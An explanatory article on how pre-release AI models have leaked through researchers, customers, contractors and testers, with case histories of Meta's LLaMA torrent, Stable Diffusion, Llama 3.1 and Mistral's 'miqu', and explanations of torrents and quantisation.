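# Leaks of pre-release and early-access AI models through research and business partners

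## How outsiders get a model before its release

Early access means that a developer lets chosen outsiders use an AI model before its general release, or instead of one. These recipients include academic researchers, business customers, artists, contractors and red teamers (testers who look for a model's faults and dangerous uses). A spokesperson for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described trials with a small group of early customers as "standard practice across the industry" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*).

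Some early-access models have leaked to people the developer had never approved. Some of these people obtained a copy of the model, while others only used it for a while. Which kind of leak is possible depends largely on how the developer provides early access.

### The file and the service

A model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful output. A computer that has the weights and the architecture, a much smaller description of how to combine them, can run the model without help from whoever trained it. LLaMA, the language model that Meta offered to researchers in 2023, came in sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the largest version takes up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits with some loss of quality,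 would reduce that to about 33 gigabytes at four bits per weight. The most capable commercial models are far bigger. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, says they take up terabytes, which helps defenders because copying out that much data is easier to notice.

Whoever obtains a model's weights avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less to generate a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) once the weights exist. The holder also needs the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. After that, nobody can monitor what the holder does with the model, and the holder can train it further and remove its refusals of dangerous requests.

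Most commercial models stay on their operator's servers, and customers use them over a network. Programs send requests to such a hosted model and receive answers through an interface called an API. Each request includes a credential, which is a password, key or token that identifies an account. The server will answer anyone who presents a valid credential, whether that is the researcher who signed the agreement or a stranger who copied the key from a chat.

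The operator of a hosted model can monitor its use and refuse access. It can log requests, filter answers, and revoke a credential so that it no longer opens the model. OpenAI says it offers its models as services partly because control of the API lets it enforce its policies. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives examples of both monitoring and refusal. The company had required customers of its Fable 5 model to accept 30-day retention of their data so that it could study attempts to get round the model's safeguards. On 12 June 2026, when a government order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic moved the same day to switch both off for every customer. This went well beyond the order's wording, presumably because the company had no quick way to sort its users by nationality. Meta had no comparable way to disable a copy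 of LLaMA on somebody's laptop.

### Four forms of early access

The oldest arrangement is to let approved researchers download the weights. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta said it would grant access case by case to academics, people affiliated with government and civil society organisations, and industrial laboratories, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Each recipient then holds a complete working copy. The developer knows who applied and whom it approved, but it cannot see what people ask the model or whether a second copy exists. Its only tools after that are legal ones, such as enforcing the licence and sending takedown requests to websites that host stray copies.

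A business customer may instead want to run the model on its own machines, often to keep confidential data in-house. Contrary Research describes the models of Mistral, a French developer, as built for companies to host themselves. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* reports that RAND treats this as one of five settings in which weights need protection, along with training, research, internal deployment and public API deployment. The customer has the file, and in practice so does any employee with sufficient rights on the customer's servers. The developer can see no more than Meta could, but it does have a contract with an identifiable firm. If it has supplied only a few firms, it can also give each copy a watermark, a hidden mark in the weights or in the model's behaviour that identifies the recipient. Neither the contract nor the watermark prevents anyone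 from copying the file.

Safety testers usually get access through an API. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort this access by depth. Black-box access means sending queries and reading the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each word it produced, and may let testers train the model further on their own data. White-box access covers the full internal calculations. Testers can have this access without receiving a copy of the model, by working through a special API or at the developer's offices while the weights stay on the developer's servers. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes the weights themselves in its definition of white-box access, so the term alone does not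 establish whether testers received a copy. In practice the developer decides how much access to give, and most outside testers get only black-box access.

Even black-box access can give outsiders a model more dangerous than the eventual product. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists what the company has given outside assessors, including early snapshots of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and "helpful-only" models that answer any request, however harmful. Someone using an assessor's credentials could therefore reach a model with weaker defences than any available to paying customers. The assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the contracts treat unreleased models and their outputs as confidential. The artists who tried Sora, OpenAI's video generator, worked under looser terms. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to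 protest unpaid work* (2024) reports that OpenAI asked them only to use the tool responsibly and not to share confidential details.

When outsiders use a model through an API, the developer can in principle see every request and close any account. However, OpenAI grants some assessors "zero-data retention", meaning it does not store what they send and receive. A team testing a model's knowledge of pathogens has sensible reasons to want that, but it probably leaves OpenAI with fewer records to search if someone misuses the team's credential.

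Businesses can receive API access in the same way. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme for finding and fixing software flaws, partners reach the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own API or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each partner is an organisation whose staff use the model, so there are surely more users than partners. David Lindner, the security chief of a software firm, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people across roughly 40 companies probably had access, though this is an outsider's guess.

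Contractors often reach a model through a vendor environment, meaning computer systems, run by or for the contractor, from which its staff use the developer's model. The weights stay with the developer. The contractor issues the logins and knows, or should know, which employee uses each one. The developer can cut off the whole environment but may have to ask the contractor who sent a particular request. When Anthropic investigated reports of unapproved use of Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described the route as one of its "third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reports that the company had found no evidence of access beyond that environment.

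### Why developers share early

Meta said it shared the weights to support research. It argued that few laboratories could afford to train or run large language models, and that this had held back work on why the models behave as they do and on known faults such as bias and making up false information. Smaller models with downloadable weights, it said, would let more people test ideas. The argument is reasonable, since some experiments require changing the weights directly, which an ordinary API does not allow.

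Safety tests can inform the decision to release a model only if they find its dangerous abilities beforehand. Charnock and colleagues stress the risk of false negatives, in which tests miss such an ability, and argue that deeper access and more time make them rarer. Time is often short. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days in most cases. OpenAI says outside assessors also guard against a company confirming its own beliefs. Its *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers beyond its regular testers to apply for access to its next models.

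Governments now want early access too. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers to give federal agencies early access to advanced models, with other "trusted partners" to get access afterwards, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear who those partners would be or whether foreign governments could qualify.

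The commercial motives for early access are simpler. According to VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the company had trained the model later known as "miqu" to start work quickly with a few selected customers. Early users find faults and show which features matter, and some become buyers. Early access also brings publicity, which is harder to separate from feedback. *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) reports that some Sora testers complained the programme served mainly as advertising, while OpenAI said artists had helped it choose features and safeguards. Both claims may well be right. Nolan found that Anthropic planned to let European chief executives try unreleased Claude abilities at a country-house retreat.

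Defensive use is the newest reason for giving outsiders early access, and it increases the number of recipients fastest. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, and gave it to organisations that maintain important software so that they could repair their code before attackers had an equivalent tool. Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with eleven named outside partners and more than 40 further organisations. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements first (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In the same announcement, the company predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools of this kind. Such a model's ability to find and exploit flaws is therefore a reason both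 to restrict it and to share it widely, and each new recipient adds credentials to protect.

### Weight leaks, access leaks and other leaks

A weight leak occurs when a copy of a model's weights reaches people the developer did not approve, and no one can reverse it. RAND wrote in 2024 that this had already happened to one leading model of its day, and perhaps two, citing press reports on LLaMA and miqu.

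An access leak occurs when unapproved people use a hosted model without obtaining its weights. They may borrow a credential, guess their way in from a contractor's account, or pay a proxy reseller, which sells the use of someone else's API account. In the Sora case, Digital Trends reports, testers placed their own authentication tokens behind a public web page. Goldman judged the exposure much less devastating than the loss of Sora's code and weights would have been. That is clearly true for the developer, which can end an access leak by revoking access once it notices the leak. Revocation does not undo what people have already done with the model, which could be much more serious if the model writes working attacks on software than if it generates video clips.

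The two kinds are harder to tell apart when testers have deeper access to a model. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester who sees word probabilities can work out a model's size and parts of its architecture, and that a tester with access to the internal calculations might be able to recover some of the weights. Someone using a borrowed credential with only black-box access can learn far less.

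An information leak reveals facts about a model without providing its weights or access to it. In March 2026, Anthropic left a draft announcement of Claude Mythos among close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store. The draft revealed the model's name and expected hacking abilities but gave no one access to the model. Such leaks can matter commercially, especially when they concern training methods. According to a later RAND report on protecting algorithmic insights, know-how can leak through a conversation or a visible screen even when the weights are on secured servers.

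Developers also lose control of models when no partner is involved. In 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published an API key on GitHub, and for about two months anyone who found it could have queried at least 60 private models (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). The 2022 theft from NovelAI, an image and story generation service, also involved no trusted outsider. Stricter rules for partners would not have prevented either incident.

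The evidence is weakest for "Oceanus", supposedly a successor to Mythos. Cyber Security News reported an alleged resale of testers' access in June 2026, but VPN Central's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions* noted that Anthropic had neither announced such a model nor confirmed a breach.

| Date | Developer and model | Who had access | What escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | NovelAI, image generator | No outside recipient; intruders broke in | Weights and source code |
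| March 2023 | Meta, LLaMA | Researchers whom Meta approved case by case | Weights |
| January 2024 | Mistral, "miqu" | An early-access business customer | A quantised, watermarked copy of the weights |
| November 2024 | OpenAI, Sora | Artists testing the model | Public use of the hosted model for about three hours |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | A contractor's worker, through a vendor environment | Use of the hosted model by a small private group, according to press reports |
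| June 2026 | Anthropic, "Oceanus" (unconfirmed) | Red teamers | API access, allegedly through a proxy reseller |

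## Weights sent to approved researchers: LLaMA and other research releases

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, and about a week later anyone could download it. The files most likely came from someone who had received a download link through Meta's research programme. There is no sign that anyone broke into Meta's computers.

### From the application form to 4chan

LLaMA was a family of four language models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta trained the two largest on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. The models were attractive because they were so capable for their size. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that, by Meta's own measurements, the 13-billion version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on numerous benchmarks. It could also run on a single data-centre graphics card that cost a few dollars an hour to rent.

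Researchers applied through a Google form. According to *LLaMA*, the page where Meta published the accompanying code, successful applicants received an email containing a "signed URL". They pasted it into a short script that downloaded the weights. A signed URL is a web address that includes a code proving that the server's owner issued the link. The server does not check who is using the link, so it generally works for anyone who has a copy.

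The leak surfaced on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* gives the poster's username as "llamanon" and places the post in a thread where users tried out chatbots for role-play. The post contained a torrent, which lets users share files directly between their computers. The magazine puts the post at about 9:45 on Thursday evening, Indian time, which would be 2 March, but The Verge and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* date it to Friday, 3 March.

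Someone then posted the link on Meta's own project page on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Anyone can propose a change to a public GitHub project by filing a "pull request", which visitors can read before the owner accepts or rejects it. The proposed change was described as a way to "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", and it placed the torrent link beside Meta's application form, apparently as a joke about the approval process. Analytics India Magazine reports that a second pull request linked to an alternative set of weights.

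The file sizes show that the torrent held all four models, although the magazine describes it as containing only the smallest and largest. Together, the four models have about 118 billion weights, which take up 236 gigabytes at two bytes each, including 130 gigabytes for the largest model. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, published *llama-dl*, a tool for downloading the leaked files, under the name shawwn. On its page he gave a count of 235,164,838,073 bytes, within half a per cent of that total. (The "219G" on the same page is the same quantity in binary gigabytes, which are about 7 per cent larger.) On 4 March the torrent was running at around 11 megabytes a second, so the full download took about six hours.

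### How a torrent works

People who download a torrent also upload it to one another. To create a torrent, the first person to share the files runs a program that cuts them into small pieces and computes a hash of each piece. A hash is a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint, because changing even one bit of the piece produces a completely different hash. The program saves the list of hashes with the file names, then hashes that list. The result, 40 characters long in LLaMA's case, identifies the entire package. A "magnet link" needs little more than those 40 characters.

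Someone who wants the files gives the magnet link to a torrent program. The program looks for other people sharing the same package, either by contacting a server called a tracker or by searching a directory spread across the participants' computers. It requests different pieces from different people and checks each piece against its hash. It can share valid pieces before the whole download has finished. A participant who has every piece and stays connected is called a seeder. Once the other participants hold a full set between them, the original uploader can disconnect without stopping the sharing.

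A company in Meta's position can do very little to stop a torrent. 4chan could delete the post, but anyone could paste the same 40-character fingerprint somewhere else. If a tracker dropped the listing, torrent programs could still find each other through the shared directory. The files become unavailable only when the people still online no longer have all the pieces between them, and even then one person with an old copy can restore the torrent under the same fingerprint. Demand also helps keep the files available, because each new downloader adds capacity, whereas a popular file costs an ordinary website more to host.

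The hashes also let strangers check that they have the same files. Presser downloaded LLaMA from Meta's own server instead of through the torrent, then pointed a torrent program at the files. The program started sharing them at once, which it would do only if every piece matched, so the torrent evidently contained what Meta had been sending to researchers. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, told The Verge that the leaked files matched the official ones.

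### The link inside the torrent

Presser found that other route by accident. In an interview posted online by shawwn (2023), he recalled starting the torrent, seeing that it would take more than 16 hours, and looking through the files that had already downloaded. One of them contained the leaker's own download link, which still worked. Presser could use it to download the models directly from Meta at 220 megabytes a second, and he told everybody about it.

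Meta disabled the link within about two hours, but Presser already had a full copy. Downloads resumed 90 minutes later, after he had put the copy on a storage service run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and changed his script to fetch the files from there. He chose that service because it did not charge for outgoing data, which is normally the main expense in giving away such large files. The link had already been in a public torrent for a day or more, where Meta could have found it as easily as Presser did.

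For Llama 2, the next version, Meta issued links that expired after 24 hours and a certain number of downloads. Such a limit might well have prevented Presser's shortcut, but it would not have stopped the torrent, because the leaker had already used the link as intended to download the weights.

### Could Meta identify the leaker?

None of the contemporary accounts gives llamanon's real name. Analytics India Magazine wrote that Meta had put a unique identifier in the model to catch leakers, and that the leaker had left it in. The magazine named no source for this, and the identifier was probably just the personal download link that Presser found.

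Presser supposed that Meta generated a separate link for each approved applicant and could look up that link in its records. This was a guess about Meta's internal systems, but a plausible one, since the links were sent by email. A match would have identified the email's recipient, but it would not have proved that this person posted the torrent, since a colleague might have used the link or an intruder might have read the mailbox.

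Some people also speculated at the time that a Meta employee was responsible. Presser doubted it, and the package contained an applicant's link, which supports his view because an employee would probably have had other ways to get the files. Meta declined to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from.

The weights themselves probably carried no watermark identifying the recipient. If Di Ferrante's comparison was exact and he had obtained his official copy separately, Meta had sent identical files to at least two recipients. This is only an inference, because The Verge does not explain how he made the comparison. If it is right, the leaker could have removed the one known clue to their identity by deleting one small file before sharing the rest.

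### Takedown notices and new copies

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*) that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but that the company still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research practices.

At the same time, Meta sent takedown requests to remove copies. Users had quickly uploaded the weights to GitHub and to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to the newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA*. The largest takedown request on record, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, asked GitHub to remove Presser's download tool on copyright grounds. GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, the original and 402 copies made by other users.

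The notice removed less than that suggests, because the central item in those repositories was a script of a few lines that downloaded the models from elsewhere. It did not affect the torrent. It also came 17 days after The Verge's date for the leak, when anyone who badly wanted the files already had them. Its legal basis was uncertain too, since it was unsettled whether copyright protects a list of numbers produced by a training program.

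Users kept making copies, and some planned for further takedowns. An account called Neko-Institute-of-Science posted *LLaMA-7B-HF*, a converted version of the smallest model, on Hugging Face with a magnet link to all four sizes. The torrent's name includes a date in April 2023, after Meta's notice to GitHub. In the Hugging Face discussion *Could someone put this file in a torrent, please?*, started by edmundronald, one user wondered why anybody would want a torrent when the site's own downloads were fast. Another suggested that it would guard against a takedown by Meta.

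### What people built with it

At first many people who tried LLaMA thought it was poor. It was a "raw" model, trained to continue a text and not to hold a conversation. A user had to type an opening such as "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and let the model finish the sentence, because a direct question often produced rambling. Presser also found that Meta's sample code did nothing to discourage the model from repeating itself, and that it set the "temperature", which controls how readily the model picks less likely words, higher than he liked. He changed these settings and thought the results came close to GPT-3. Volunteers who had the weights still lacked some of Meta's know-how, but they made up much of the difference in a few days.

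Hardware was the larger obstacle. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing demands would be the "number one constraint", as most people did not own machines that could run the largest version. Quantisation quickly lowered that barrier. At one byte per weight, the 65-billion-parameter model shrinks to about 65 gigabytes, and by 5 March a user had reported running it on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card rented for $1.50 an hour. At half a byte per weight, the 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 3.5 gigabytes. By 9 March, *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer* (cedrickchee, 2023) had instructions for graphics cards with as little as 6 gigabytes of memory and pointed readers to new torrents of the compressed weights.

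Others ran the models without graphics cards. The programmer Simon Willison got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a MacBook. In April, Justine (2023) described a faster way to load the weights in llama.cpp, a free program for running the models on ordinary computers, and told new users to request access from Meta. Such tools worked equally well for approved researchers and people who had downloaded the torrent, so it is hard to say how much of this work depended on the leak. But the leak certainly let more people use and improve the tools.

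A team at Stanford University trained LLaMA further to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca, but withheld its weights while discussing their release with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* argued that Meta's rules would restrain conscientious researchers but not bad actors, who would use the leaked files. The article also reported that Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned the 13-billion-parameter model into a chatbot nicknamed BasedGPT, which users got to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately, in which case the most notorious early use of LLaMA did not depend on the leak.

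### The senators' letter and Meta's open releases

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading members of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, given how few protections came with it. They asked what risk assessment Meta had made, how many researchers it had approved and on what criteria, and whether it had considered giving them access through an API or a restricted environment on its own machines.

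The senators also complained that LLaMA lacked safeguards. ChatGPT refused a request to write a note in the voice of someone's son begging for money, while LLaMA complied. This complaint is weaker than it looks, because anyone with the leaked weights could have trained such refusals away. The question about an API was more searching, because an API would have kept the files at Meta, though it would have limited the research somewhat.

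Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, VentureBeat reported, but told staff that Meta remained committed to open science. Several people in the field defended the company. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, did not consider the release an unacceptable risk, since LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best commercial models. He added that withholding LLaMA would have made little difference, since a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates had just released a better model, Falcon. That argument is weaker for March than for June, since in March CyberScoop described LLaMA as the most powerful language model available to the public.

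In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, including most businesses. According to Fortune (2024), the leak was part of the background to this decision, and the first model became popular with developers afterwards because it was free and very capable. Two of Meta's research leaders, Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau, pressed for a wide release of Llama 2, arguing that outside developers would improve it faster and at lower cost, as they had with the leaked model. The leak may not have caused the decision, since both already favoured openness and Meta had called the first model a step towards "democratizing access". Meta kept to this policy with Llama 3.1 in 2024. According to Willison (2026), it returned to downloadable weights in 2026 with the 30-billion-weight Muse Glimmer, under a standard open-source licence simpler than the Llama licences.

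In March 2023, Biderman warned that ignoring a developer's terms would make relations between researchers and the public more adversarial and discourage companies from sharing. The opposite happened at Meta, but a company less keen on open release might have become less willing to share, as she expected.

### The warnings and what came of them

In March 2023, Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, told people to "get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, thought Meta had ended up with the worst of both open and closed release, because the model was still fairly closed to the public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that nobody fully knew what these models could do, so each one in wide circulation raised the odds that somebody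 would discover a truly dangerous ability in it. His argument concerns the whole series of releases, so it would not be refuted if LLaMA proved harmless.

Defenders of open access argued that wide testing exposes faults and that closed models would give a few companies control of the technology. They also doubted the forecasts of misuse. Within days of the leak, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study the limits of AI, pointed out that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time and that there seemed to be no documented cases. So soon after the leak, their evidence could only come from earlier models. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building an open alternative to LLaMA, told VentureBeat that spammers had much cheaper ways to write their messages. He had a commercial interest in the debate, but also long experience of building anti-spam systems.

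Presser compared LLaMA with GPT-2, a much smaller OpenAI model that people had called dangerous in 2019 but nobody worried about four years later. He did not think the comparison would hold for ever, and allowed that models might become dangerous within ten years. He wrote that random people should not experiment with nuclear weapons in their basements, "but we're not there yet" with AI models.

The misuse recorded in the following months was small in scale. Besides BasedGPT, the senators cited people who used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Siegel warned in *‘RedPilled AI’* (June 2023) that language models were becoming a new weapon for radicalisation on 4chan. None of this was the flood of fraud that Ladish predicted, and the senators, who had every reason to mention one, wrote that the full scope of possible abuse "remains to be seen".

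A person who receives a fraudulent email cannot tell which model wrote it, so much misuse of the leaked weights could have gone unrecorded. From July 2023 anyone could get Llama 2 legally, which makes it nearly impossible to separate later harm caused by the leak from harm that Meta's own releases would have made possible anyway. The forecast of immediate mass misuse seems to have been wrong, or at least nobody has documented such misuse. But LLaMA had modest abilities and took some skill to run, so its leak is weak evidence of what would happen if a much stronger model leaked.

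### Stable Diffusion, SDXL 0.9 and Llama 3.1

The other known or alleged leaks of this type involved models that their developers were about to publish anyway. In such a leak, the developer mostly loses control over timing and the benefit of any safeguards it had planned to add before launch.

In August 2022, the London company Stability AI let approved researchers download the weights of Stable Diffusion, its text-to-image model, from Hugging Face, according to the company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), published on 18 August, reported that just over a thousand researchers had access, starting the previous week. Stability AI released the model to the public on 22 August. ActuIA, a French publication on AI, reported that the model leaked before then and that people on 4chan used it to make nude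 images.

If the files came from one of the researchers, they leaked no more than about two weeks before the release. The exact date and the person responsible are unknown. More than 10,000 other people had been testing the model, but they used a hosted service and would have had no weights to leak. A researcher's copy would have been version 1.3, while the public got version 1.4, which had received only slightly more training, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. The public package also included an adjustable filter for unwanted images. So the leak gave people on 4chan a short head start with an unfiltered model that they could soon have obtained legally. The misuse was quicker and more obvious than any on record for LLaMA, probably because making an offensive picture takes one sentence of instructions, while running a fraud takes much more work.

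A later dispute over Stable Diffusion shows that partners may not agree on what counts as a leak. Runway, which had helped to create the model, published a version on Hugging Face, and Stability AI asked the site to remove it, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. julien-c, a Hugging Face employee, wrote in *Legal issue(s)* that the site did not know what agreement, if any, the two companies had. Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request. Unlike a researcher who had accepted a licence, Runway had its own claim to the weights as a co-developer.

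Stability AI began another research release in June 2023 with SDXL 0.9, a larger image model. Researchers applied with an academic email address and accepted a non-commercial licence, and the company planned a full release for mid-July. Anyone could already use the model through Stability AI's hosted service, so a leak of the weights would have added only the ability to run it privately and modify it. The weights are said to have spread beyond the approved group in July, which would have been less than four weeks before version 1.0 came out on the 26th. This account is unconfirmed and includes no name or precise date.

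Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model of 2024, may not belong with research releases. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* gives its official release date as 23 July 2024. That day, GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that the weights had appeared on Hugging Face the day before, allegedly by accident, and that a download was circulating on 4chan. The newsletter gives the size as almost 820 gigabytes. A summary by NewBeeNLP, in *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM*, gives it as 763.84, which is the same size in binary gigabytes. At two bytes each, 405 billion weights should occupy 810 gigabytes, so the file was at least about the right size for the real model.

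Accounts of the leak's origin conflict. NewBeeNLP guessed that the owner of a Hugging Face repository had failed to make it private in time. Longport, a financial news site, traced the leak to a GitHub page of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but that claim may concern only the model's test scores, which leaked at about the same time. Neither account has been confirmed, but either would suggest that the leak came from somebody preparing for the launch, not from a researcher with early access. The leak had little practical effect because it came about a day before the official release and the file was far too large for an ordinary computer to run. Many of the people who began downloading it from 4chan could have had the official version before they found a machine that could run it.

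## Weights given to a business customer: Mistral's "miqu"

In late January 2024, a language model called miqu-1-70b appeared on Hugging Face without a developer's name. It turned out to be Mistral's. The company had given the weights to a few business customers so that they could run the model themselves, and an employee of one customer leaked them.

### The upload and the guesses

A user called miqudev posted the files on about 28 January, and someone linked to them on 4chan the same day. In the description, miqudev called the model the "first model in the potential series" and told users to write their prompts in Mistral's format and not to change the settings that let the model handle 32,000 tokens at once. The description survives in another user's copy, *miqu 70b* on Hugging Face.

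Both LLaMA and miqu reached the public through 4chan. In the comments under Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance*, one reader objected to press descriptions of the board as a haven of toxicity. The reader wrote that its thread on running language models at home was one of the few places where developers talked freely, and that developers there often knew of things days before the press did.

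Users quickly suspected Mistral. VentureBeat reported that Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, asked whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". Miqu also used Mistral's prompt format, the set of markers that separates a user's request from the model's reply. This was weak evidence of the model's origin. A model works best with the markers it saw in training, but any developer can train a model on Mistral's markers, and the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 used nearly the same ones.

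The test scores were more suggestive. On 30 January a user called N8 Programs reported that the model scored 83.5 on EQ-Bench, a test of how well a model judges the emotions of characters in a dialogue. According to the post, which TechBriefly (2024) quotes, this beat Mistral Medium, the best model Mistral sold, and every other language model except GPT-4. Second State (2024) reported that another tester found miqu came just behind Mistral Medium on MT-Bench, which grades answers in short conversations, and solved about 61 per cent of the programming problems in HumanEval.

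Similar scores left several explanations open. Smol AI, a digest of developers' online chats, recorded a debate over whether miqu was a Llama 2 model that someone had trained further, a leak of Mistral Medium, or a "distillation", meaning a model trained to imitate Mistral Medium's answers. A good imitation would also have given similar answers, so comparing the two models' replies could not have settled the question. Others suspected that Mistral had deliberately leaked the model for publicity, which was not far-fetched, since the company had released its previous model, Mixtral, as a bare torrent link.

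### Mensch's confirmation and the Llama 2 origin

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, ended most of the speculation on 31 January when he wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. He did not name the employee or the customer, or explain how Mistral had identified them. The watermark may have helped Mistral do so, if each customer's copy carried a different one.

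Mensch also said that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster, and that the training finished the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B. That was in late September 2023, so the model was about four months old when it leaked. Starting from Meta's weights saved Mistral the time and cost of training a large model from scratch.

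Outside researchers later confirmed the Llama 2 part of this account from the weights alone. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares matching sets of weights in two models and calculates how likely a resemblance at least that close would be if the models had been trained separately, each from its own random starting weights. For Llama 2 and miqu, the probability was about 2 in 10 to the power of 308, roughly the smallest number that ordinary software can store. For two other models with the same architecture, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin, the results were 0.571 and 0.539, as expected for unrelated models. The researchers had only a converted copy of the quantised leak, so the resemblance had survived both quantisation and conversion. The test cannot show who did the later training. The evidence for that is Mensch's word, and he had little reason to claim a leak that was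 not his.

### Why a customer had the weights

Mistral planned from the start to let customers hold its models. In its 2023 pitch to investors, reposted as *Mistral.AI Strategic Memo* (2024), the company promised that the architecture and trained weights would "always be accessible to our customers", whether the model was open source or licensed. It also planned to give full access to its best unpublished model to outside integrators, the consultancies that build software into a client's systems. Smith and Lewin (2023) reported in *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral* that the pitch helped the company raise €105 million four weeks after its launch, when it had no product.

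For customers, the argument for having the weights was mainly about confidentiality. A bank or hospital that uses a model through an API has to send its data to the model's operator, and a European firm that sends personal data to an American operator may bring that data within reach of American law. If the firm runs the model on its own servers, the data need not leave the firm. Mistral also argued that customers could build better products if they could connect their own systems to the inside of a model instead of only exchanging text with it. Customers also gain some independence from the developer. TechTarget's *Mistral’s €3B round shows value beyond AI benchmarks* points out that a firm that has spent months testing one version of a model can, with the right licence and hardware, keep running it after the developer retires the hosted service.

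This gave Mistral a way to win customers who would not buy from OpenAI and to learn from them what to build next. Mistral was a new company with a handful of staff, and adapting Llama 2 let it start working with customers before its own large models were ready.

Each new customer increased the risk of a leak, because the people who installed the model, connected it to other software and kept it running could copy the file. A contract gives the customer a reason to be careful, since Mistral could sue it or stop doing business with it, but an employee who uploads the file from an anonymous account may not expect to suffer any of the consequences. The founders almost certainly knew of the danger, since two of them, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had led the work on LLaMA at Meta.

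The same memo said that most of the market's value would lie in the models themselves, and that Mistral would keep its strongest ones for "negotiated access". This is hard to fully reconcile with the promise of weights for every customer. The models that earn the most are the ones that large clients most want to run themselves.

### Quantisation and its arithmetic

Developers usually store each weight of a finished model in 16 bits, or two bytes, so 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes. At 5 bits each, they would take up about 44 gigabytes.

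To reduce each weight from 16 bits to 5, a program divides the weights into small groups. For each group it records the lowest value and the size of a step, then replaces every weight with the number of the nearest step. Five bits can express 32 numbers, from 0 to 31. Suppose the weights in one group run from −0.31 to 0.31, so that the 32 levels lie 0.02 apart. Weights of 0.137 and 0.125 are both closest to level 22, which stands for 0.13. The program stores only the 22, and whoever runs the model gets 0.13 back in both cases. Each error is small, and a model's answers depend on so many weights that the errors mostly do little harm.

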